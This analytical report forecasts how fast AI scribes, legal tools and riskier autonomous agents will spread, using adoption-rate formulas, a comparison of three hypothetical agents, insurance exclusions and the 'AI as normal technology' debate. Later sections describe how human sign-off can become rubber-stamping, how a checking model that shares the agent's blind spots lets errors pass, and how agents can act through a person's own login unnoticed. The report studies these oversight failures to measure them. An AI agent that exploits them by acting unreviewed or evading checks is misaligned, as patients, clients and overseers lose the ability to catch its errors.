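Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains another way to divide fast tools from slow ones in IESE Business School's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). A point solution improves an existing procedure, and an application solution makes a new one possible. An organisation can adopt either without changing much else. A system solution is only worthwhile if the organisation also changes related work, so it spreads slowly. Gans compares this to electricity. Twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only a small fraction of American factories and homes had power, and it took decades to work out how to redesign factories around it.

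Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb modeled this idea mathematically in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). In their model, the second of two decisions has to match the first. Without AI, the first decision-maker always picks the option that is most often right, so the second always knows what to prepare for. AI makes the first decision more accurate but less predictable, which makes the second harder.

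Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment and a scheduler books the follow-up that goes with it. The standard treatment is right for 80% of patients. In a loosely linked clinic, the right treatment is worth 10 points and a matching booking is worth 4, and each counts even if the other is wrong. In a tightly linked clinic, the two are worth 20 points together, but nothing unless both are right. AI tells the doctor the right treatment every time. The scheduler books for the standard treatment unless the doctor sends a message. Each message subtracts 2 points, and the doctor sends one only when the treatment is not the standard one.

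| Average value per patient | No AI | AI, no message | AI with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely linked clinic | 12.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Tightly linked clinic | 16.0 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

AI helps straight away in the loosely linked clinic. In the tightly linked one, it adds nothing until the scheduler's work changes too, and then it adds much more. In general, the gain from AI without messages is m(1 − ρ)(α − γ), where m is how loosely linked the work is, from 0 to 1, ρ is how often the standard choice is right, α is the value of getting the first decision right, and γ is the value of matching it. The gain is zero when the work is tightly linked (m = 0), however accurate the AI, and negative when matching matters more than being right (γ > α).

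A scribe is clearly a point solution, because the doctor still sees the patient and signs the note, and nobody else in the clinic has to change anything. The eye exam is closer to a system solution, since it moves screening from eye specialists to family clinics, which then need a camera and a way to track referrals. Stroke triage falls in between. It changes who sees the images first, but the specialists, ambulances and operating rooms were already in place.

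A powerful AI can add little if the system around it follows an old rule. In *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, the same three economists use the example of schools that group children by age. An AI that picks the best next lesson for each child is of limited use if the child must stay with the class and the teacher knows only that year's curriculum. Mammography is similar. AI saves labour in Sweden, where two radiologists read each scan, but not in the US, where only one does.

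The distinction helps explain the three conditions. When the same person does the task, signs it and can check it, the tool replaces one step and that person remains responsible. A tool that removes the signature requires a system change, because someone else has to take on the responsibility, as in Utah.

### Few cases and unequal measures

Eleven tools are too few to separate seven predictors statistically, especially since several of the tools are well known because they spread fast. Anyone judging how much effort a tool takes to check also knows whether it succeeded, and could easily rate the effort as low because it did.

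The Scottsdale survey offers a partial remedy, because its 37 uses include many that did not spread. Only 10% of health systems had deployed AI translation in any area, and a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't check a translation. Only 7% had deployed chart summaries for clinics, which a doctor can check only by reading the chart. Both cases fit the account, but AI notes for nurses do not fit it well. Only one system had deployed them, although nurses also write a lot and would also be in the room. Perhaps the products were less mature, or hospitals saw less return because a nurse's notes don't usually raise the bill.

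Differences between buyers are a rival explanation for why some AI tools spread faster. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025), in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*, found more AI in larger hospitals and in metropolitan areas. The link with size isn't limited to hospitals. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2022), in *AI adoption in America*, found that in 2018 fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI-related technologies, though most very large firms used at least one. Size probably explains who adopts first, but it can't explain why the same large health systems reported success with documentation more often than with diagnosis.

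Better language models seem to have been necessary for most of the recent fast cases, but they don't seem to explain which uses succeeded. Scribes, legal drafting and staff assistants all depend on the models that became good in 2023, and Poon and colleagues credit generative AI with making scribes ready for the market sooner. Clinicians have made much less use of draft replies and chart summaries, although these rely on the same models. Stroke triage spread quickly in England before 2023, so fast adoption did not always depend on better language models.

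The differences in measurement are a harder problem. Hospital figures count buyers, legal figures mostly count people, and the CAD figure counts scans, so ranking all eleven tools by speed would be mostly guesswork. Comparisons within one row of the third table, or between scribes and draft replies in the same hospitals, are much more reliable.

### When signing becomes a formality

This explanation depends on people checking a tool's output when they can do so easily, and they may not. A doctor with another patient waiting saves the most time by approving a draft that looks fine without checking it, and a tool whose output people approve unread would spread especially fast.

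The evidence on scribes can't rule this out. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper on training junior doctors to use scribes, argues that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and that published studies measure time and burden rather than either of these conditions. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, a 2026 paper with contributors from universities and industry, adds that clinicians tend to trust automated output too readily and lack the time and training to fact-check it.

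Even in careful pilots, physicians formally check only a small share of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally rated 356 (4.7%) for errors. They may have read the others closely before signing, but the ratings don't measure that.

Human review makes a large difference when it happens. The review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare cites a study of older speech-recognition software in which human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If clinicians had reviewed only half of those notes, about 36% would still have contained such an error. Today's scribes make different mistakes, so their figures would differ.

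The order of work affects how independently people check the AI's output. *Explainability matters* cites radiology research in which people's judgement stayed most independent when the AI read the scan after they had formed their own view. AI scribes and AI legal assistants, however, write the first draft. Doctors have at least heard the conversation before they see the draft, but a lawyer who asks for a first draft on an unfamiliar point may have no view of their own to compare it with.

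Tools whose output is easy to check may spread faster because users feel able to check it, whether or not they do. A hospital could find out whether clinicians check by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many remain in the signed notes.

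## How fast riskier AI agents are likely to spread

Most of the tools that spread quickly draft text or raise an alert, and a professional decides what happens next. An AI agent can take the next step itself, by sending the letter or making the payment. Four features make an agent riskier:

- It acts instead of drafting, so its output changes something in the world, such as an account balance or a list of medicines.
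- It acts without sign-off on each step, so nobody has a routine chance to stop a mistake.
- It can do harm that is hard to undo. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but a patient can't return a tablet they have swallowed.
- Its errors are costly to detect, because finding one takes expertise, time or information that the agent never collected.

An agent can have some of these features without the others, as bank chatbots do.

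For most of the tools that spread fast, a professional signed the output and could check it with little effort. Riskier agents lack one or both of these safeguards, so they should spread more slowly than AI scribes did, other things being equal. But an agent that finishes a job saves more labour than one that stops at a draft, so organisations have a reason to remove the sign-off once they trust the agent.

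### Three agents compared

Suppose that three agents all work without anyone approving each case:

- The appeals agent works for a clinic. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the agent reads the refusal and the patient's record, writes an appeal and submits it.
- The money agent works for a firm that manages clients' savings. It reads a client's instructions and moves money between accounts and investments.
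- The prescription agent works for a doctor. It follows a patient's test results and symptoms, and raises, lowers or stops a medicine.

| Predictor | Appeals agent | Money agent | Prescription agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden relieved | Good, since it takes over disliked paperwork | Mixed, since it saves staff time but clients may want a person | Mixed, since doctors see dosing as their own judgement |
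| Liability and sign-off | Mixed, since the clinic already answers for its claims | Poor, since the firm answers for transfers nobody approved | Poor, since a doctor answers for a change they didn't make |
| Checking cost | Mixed, since staff can compare the letter with the record | Mixed, since the amount is easy to check but the client's intention isn't | Poor, since the important fact may not be in the record |
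| Workflow fit | Good | Mixed, since payment systems have approval steps | Good, since record systems already send prescriptions |
| Bundling | Good, since record and billing vendors can add it | Mixed | Good, since record vendors can add it |
| Payment | Good, since the clinic recovers lost income | Good, since the firm keeps the savings | Unclear |
| Proof of benefit | Mixed, though recovered payments are easy to count | Poor | Poor, since Utah's results cover renewals only |

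These scores are judgements, but the order seems fairly reliable. The appeals agent scores best on nearly every predictor, and its mistakes are usually reversible because a clinic can often appeal again. It also has a head start, since 26% of physicians in a survey by Doximity, the online doctors' network, used AI to write patient support letters, according to TechTarget. The main danger is that the agent invents a symptom in an appeal, which could amount to a false claim.

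The prescription agent rates well on workflow fit and bundling, the two factors that helped hospitals switch on draft replies quickly. So hospitals might acquire it early but leave it off or limit it to suggestions.

### How the choice of comparison drives a forecast

A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question, and takes a starting rate from it. A simple formula turns two adoption figures into a rate. Let p be the share of people or organisations using a tool, and define

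L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The yearly rate r is the change in L over one year. If a tool spreads along the usual S-shaped curve and eventually reaches everyone, r stays the same every year. The number of years it takes to get from one share to another is then the difference in L divided by r.

L, the log-odds of adoption, is −2.94 at 5% adoption and 0 at 50%, so going from 5% to 50% takes 2.94/r years, where r is the yearly increase in L. In the 8am survey, legal professionals' use of general AI tools rose from 31% to 69% in a year. L rose from −0.80 to 0.80, so r was 1.6, and at that rate the rise from 5% to 50% takes about 1.8 years.

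Doctors' use of voice documentation, which includes AI scribes, gives a much slower forecast. Doximity's *2026 AI Report* (2026) found that 20% of doctors used it in April 2025 and 29% in January 2026. L rose by 0.49 in less than a year, so r was at least 0.49 and the same journey would take at most 6 years. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) gives the dates of the two survey waves. Their midpoints are about eight and a half months apart, which implies an r of 0.69 and a journey of about 4.3 years.

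Riskier uses have grown more slowly still. The share of US physicians using AI to help with diagnosis was 11% in 2023, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and 17% in 2026, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The same formula works for the other cases:

| Past case | Change | r | Years from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals using general AI tools | 31% to 69% in one year | 1.6 | 1.8 |
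| English stroke hospitals with stroke AI | 5% to 77% in three years | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| US hospitals with generative AI in the record system | 32% to 61% in one year | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Law firms with tools made for lawyers | 21% to 34% in one year | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| Doctors using voice documentation | 20% to 29% in under a year | at least 0.49 | up to 6 |
| US office-based physicians with electronic records | 17% to 82% in ten years | 0.31 | 9.5 |
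| Doctors using AI to help with diagnosis | 11% to 17% in about three years | 0.17 | about 17 |

The forecast for a new agent can therefore range from 2 to 17 years, depending on which past case the forecaster thinks it resembles. The arithmetic does very little to make that choice more certain.

Estimates of r can vary widely even within a single series. LawNext reports that legal professionals' use of general AI tools rose from 27% to 31% in one year. Those two figures give an r of 0.19, which implies that going from 5% to 50% takes 15 years. A year later, use had reached 69%. Part of that jump may come from the survey itself, because LawNext's description of the tools behind the 69% includes some made for lawyers.

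The rates also have four more general weaknesses:

- **Samples.** The 8am respondents mostly work alone or in very small firms. Doximity's 3,151 physicians are not a representative sample, according to eMarketer, and Doximity itself offers a scribe.
- **Ceilings.** The formula assumes that everyone will eventually use the tool. If only 40% of doctors ever want voice documentation, the right formula is ln(p / (0.4 − p)). Then r is at least 0.97, about twice as high, yet use never reaches 50%.
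- **Depth.** In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An agent in half of all banks might handle a tiny share of their payments.
- **Selection.** Forecasters calculate rates for tools that took off. The autonomous eye exam has no r in the table because it probably never reached 1% of Americans with diabetes, let alone 5%. Even at the lawyers' rate, going from 0.5% to 5% would take another year and a half.

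The prescription agent is closest to AI for diagnosis, which has the lowest rate in the table. The appeals agent looks more like generative AI in hospital record systems, because it does administrative work and a hospital could get it from an existing supplier.

### "AI as normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They expect its largest effects to take as long, even if the models improve quickly.

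Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about high-stakes uses has three parts, the first of which is historical. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since a complex model is harder to test for every situation in which it will be used.

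AI systems tend to improve more slowly when their mistakes can cause harm. A chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times in a few hours, because losing does no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because each round of improvement required real driving, which developers could expand only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the resulting difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably.

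The third part is that people and organisations change their habits slowly, even when software reaches them instantly.

They cite the first Epic sepsis score to show how hard it is to test a complex model before use, but the example fits their argument badly. Many hospitals kept using the score after outside researchers had found it inaccurate, so bad test results don't necessarily stop a tool that an institution can simply switch on.

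The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, published the main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It makes three points about diffusion:

1. The boldest adopters set the speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones, such as courts and hospital committees.
2. Language models are so general that people can use them without their institution. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.
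3. Time spent is a poor measure of importance, because a politician's aide could get a bad policy from a chatbot in one session.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most past technologies, measured by number of users.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most tasks in a risky profession are mundane. In the AMA's survey, the share of doctors who used AI to help with diagnosis rose by only one percentage point between 2023 and 2024.

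That share has since grown faster, to 17%, but it is still well below the 76% in the study the critics cite. The two questions must have measured different things. A doctor who once asked a chatbot about a drug interaction could count toward the 76% but not the 17%.

AI agents that act are likely to spread more slowly than tools that advise or draft. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's Princeton essay are more convincing about the advisory tools, which lawyers adopted faster than their firms did and much faster than the essay would suggest. The essay's account fits agents better, because agents need permissions that cautious institutions and regulators control. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone but can't authorize it to prescribe, and a bank clerk can't give it access to the payment system.

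In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI will spread gradually until it can do virtually everything that top humans can do. They expect industries to hand over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough. They also agreed that AI should be useful wherever a person can reasonably verify the work, but might still be unusable in 2029 in settings that demand very high assurance.

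The two sides still disagree widely about what comes afterwards. Three members of the fast camp gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think building such AI would itself require long experience in the real world. They concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

In 2026 the debate moved on to risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also accepts many of the Princeton authors' points about diffusion, but objects that these points lead them to understate AI's impact.

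Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their view of what agents can do. In May 2026 they and three colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck (Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*). If so, permission and reliability are now bigger obstacles than ability.

### Routes around the brakes

An agent could reach regulated work quickly in four ways. The first is through updates to software an organisation already has. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) describes AI scribes that detect during a visit that a patient with diabetes isn't taking a recommended drug, then prepare an order for the doctor to sign and a request for the insurer's approval. Akula, a data architect at a US health system, says most hospitals treat these additions as ordinary feature upgrades, and cites a survey in which only 10% of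 organisations had a formal board to oversee AI.

When an update gives a scribe a different kind of task, the scribe keeps the trust it earned as a note-taker. But under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software that supports clinical decisions avoids regulation as a medical device only if the clinician can independently verify the reasoning behind its recommendations. A scribe that queues an order for signature could meet that condition, but one that sends the order itself probably couldn't. Updates therefore lead more easily to agents that prepare actions than to agents that take them.

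Individuals can also use agents without permission. Lawyers' own use of AI exceeds their firms' adoption, and 43% of the 8am respondents said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to write one. Among physicians in the Doximity survey, 47% called their hospital's AI policies confusing or still evolving (HIT Consultant (2026)).

So far, unsanctioned use has mostly involved drafting and research. But an agent that works through a person's own browser has that person's access. An employee who is logged in to an insurer's website could let an agent submit appeals there, and the insurer might never notice. Payments and prescriptions are harder, because banks and record systems often require a second approval or a fresh proof of identity. The appeals agent could therefore realistically spread early through unsanctioned use, but the payment and prescription agents are unlikely to.

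Regulators' pilots are the third route, and the only one that openly aims at removing the professional. Utah has shown that a state can approve a pilot in months but can also tighten the conditions for moving past the first stage. Pilots probably matter most as models for other states' laws.

Making agents' actions easier to check could do more than any of these, because it would remove the reason many tools stalled. Narayanan and Kapoor list several methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A second AI can judge each proposed action, an agent can pass uncertain cases to a person, and designers can make actions reversible or stop the system automatically when something looks wrong. They think requiring a person to approve everything usually fails, because the person starts approving without reading or a less careful competitor wins.

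Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A checking model flags 18 of the wrong ones and also 5% of the right ones, which makes 67 flags. A person who reviews only those checks about a fifteenth of the actions, and two errors get through. Now suppose the checker is built on the same model as the agent and tends to miss the same errors, so it flags only 10 of the wrong actions. The reviewer sees 59 flags, a similar number, but 10 errors get through. An organisation would discover the difference only by checking a random sample of the unflagged actions.

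### Insurers, incidents and liability

Insurance could slow the spread of AI agents, because organisations are reluctant to use tools that their policies don't cover. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses under ordinary business, professional and cyber policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers worry about errors that repeat. A faulty AI inspection system on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims.

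In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most US insurers use for general business liability, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, a term defined widely enough to include agents built on language models. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions cover, which protects professionals who make mistakes in their work.

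It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* included a prediction that 95% would do so immediately, which was probably much too high. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), published in July, reported that an executive who helped write the forms didn't know the number. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

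Counting exclusions may also miss some of the change in insurance cover. *The End of Silent AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers are narrowing cover through revised definitions and application questions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), however, argues that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI failures. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

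The standard exclusions apply to general business liability, not to doctors' malpractice insurance, so they would have little effect on the prescription agent. Berkley's exclusion is more of a problem for the money agent, because a firm that sends a client's savings to the wrong place would normally claim on its errors and omissions policy. Similar exclusions in malpractice insurance could stop prescribing pilots altogether, because Utah requires companies in its programme to insure AI errors or cover the losses themselves.

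Any slowdown caused by insurers excluding AI from their policies may be temporary. Twenty years ago insurers excluded hacking from their standard policies, and a large market for separate cyber insurance followed. Lyons expects the same to happen faster with AI, and companies including Munich Re already sell cover for generative AI. Insurers might then speed up adoption by telling organisations which controls to have in place.

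Incidents have usually changed the rules or hurt one company, and have rarely ended a use of technology. After the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that pause the market, but automated trading continued. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo, which kept operating. Sanctions for citations invented by AI didn't stop lawyers from using it. A death that investigators traced to a prescription agent could have a wider effect, because only a few pilots exist and their opponents are already organised.

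Lawsuits so far provide little evidence about agents. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related suits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Most were about issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and companies' statements to investors, and few could have involved an agent acting on its own.

New liability laws could speed or slow the spread of riskier agents. A law that protected doctors from liability for AI mistakes would make them more willing to use a prescription agent, but would leave injured patients with fewer people to sue unless the vendor took on the liability. A law that made developers pay would reassure clinics but could drive out small vendors, and vendor liability alone did little to spread the eye exam. In the AMA's 2024 survey, doctors ranked increased oversight first among the regulatory actions that would raise their confidence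 in AI (AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*), but by 2026 they ranked liability rules first.

### Forecasts of agent adoption

Few published forecasts separate agents that take actions from those that only draft, so the best available substitute is organisations' stated plans. Such plans have been a fairly accurate guide to the adoption of low-risk tools, such as generative AI in hospital record systems.

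No more than 9% of British financial firms used AI agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes, or expected to within a year. This suggests that agents with real authority will spread slowly for at least another year. Firms' plans have been more reliable than regulators' predictions, since the Financial Conduct Authority expected consumer-facing agents too early.

The growth formula can project adoption beyond the firms' plans, with all the weaknesses described above. If 9% of British financial firms had payment agents by late 2027, half would have them by spring 2029 at the lawyers' rate, or by mid-2032 at the doctors' rate of 0.49. The later date is more plausible, because the firms that haven't planned such agents are probably more cautious than those that have. Most early payment agents will probably work under low limits.

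A reasonable estimate is that half of US hospitals will have an appeals agent within two to five years of the first 5% getting one, at first with a person approving each appeal. The prescription agent has no starting share to extrapolate from, because even Utah doesn't let its renewal agent change a dose. Prescription agents will probably handle fewer than 5% of US dose changes in 2030.

Agents could spread faster than these estimates, which are based on past tools. Models are improving quickly, which should make agents more reliable and easier to check. But better models don't by themselves give an agent legal authority, so faster AI progress should speed up adoption of the appeals agent more than adoption of the prescription agent.

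### Why slow spread doesn't cap the risk

The harm an agent does depends on how many actions it takes, how often it makes mistakes and how serious they are. The share of organisations using it matters much less. Suppose 1% of the roughly one million US doctors used an agent that made 20 prescription changes a day for each of them. An adoption survey would find that few doctors used it, but it would make 200,000 changes a day, and one serious error per 1,000 changes would harm 200 patients a day.

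An agent's errors also tend to be alike. Doctors' mistakes vary, but a faulty update could cause an agent to make the same mistake for every patient with the same kidney problem. Slow adoption helps here only if early users look for errors and report them, so that the fault can be fixed before the product reaches more clinics.

Harm can also come from outside regulated sectors. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument that adoption will be slow doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use an agent to defraud a bank's customers while the bank's own agent is still awaiting approval. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they favour stronger defences across society over limits on what companies may release.

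Members of the AI Futures Project worry mostly about early adoption by AI companies, government staff and the military, none of which waits for a medical board or a banking supervisor. Patients can also bypass their doctors. Some already tell one another online to ask ChatGPT instead, and a general agent that can shop online could order medicines from a foreign website that no state licenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another exception to their optimism about accidents. A company that controls a very large number of devices or accounts could cause a catastrophe before its carelessness put it out of business.

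### What a forecaster should watch

Headline adoption of "AI agents" is a poor indicator, because it mixes agents that search and summarise with agents that move money. The more useful measures track what agents may do alone:

| Indicator | Latest figure or state | Sign of faster spread |
|---|---|---|
| British financial firms whose agents act with little human involvement | 2% in 2026 | Above 10% in the next survey |
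| Firms using agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes, or expecting to within a year | No more than 9% | Firms with such agents also raise their spending limits |
| Utah's prescription renewals | A doctor was still approving each one after seven months | The AI passes to later stages, or another state copies the plan in law |
| Doctors using AI to help with diagnosis | 17% in 2026 | A rise of more than 10 points in a year |
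| Scribes that prepare orders | The doctor signs each order | Vendors let some orders go out unsigned |
| Insurers' treatment of AI | Most policies silent in September 2026 | Affordable malpractice cover for autonomous AI |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., Berkman Klein Center, 2026) proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that is right 99% of the time may still fail at unpredictable moments, so a hospital would want to know whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice and how bad its worst answers are. Published reliability figures from independent testers would be one sign that riskier agents could spread faster, because they would make those agents much easier to insure and approve.

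The other is a general personal assistant that works without special set-up. A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying that such an assistant would significantly change his assessment if it appeared in 2025 or 2026. People would then bring agents to work as they brought chatbots, and it would be worth measuring the share of professionals who let an agent act through their own accounts. None of the regular surveys of doctors, lawyers or bankers described here measures this.
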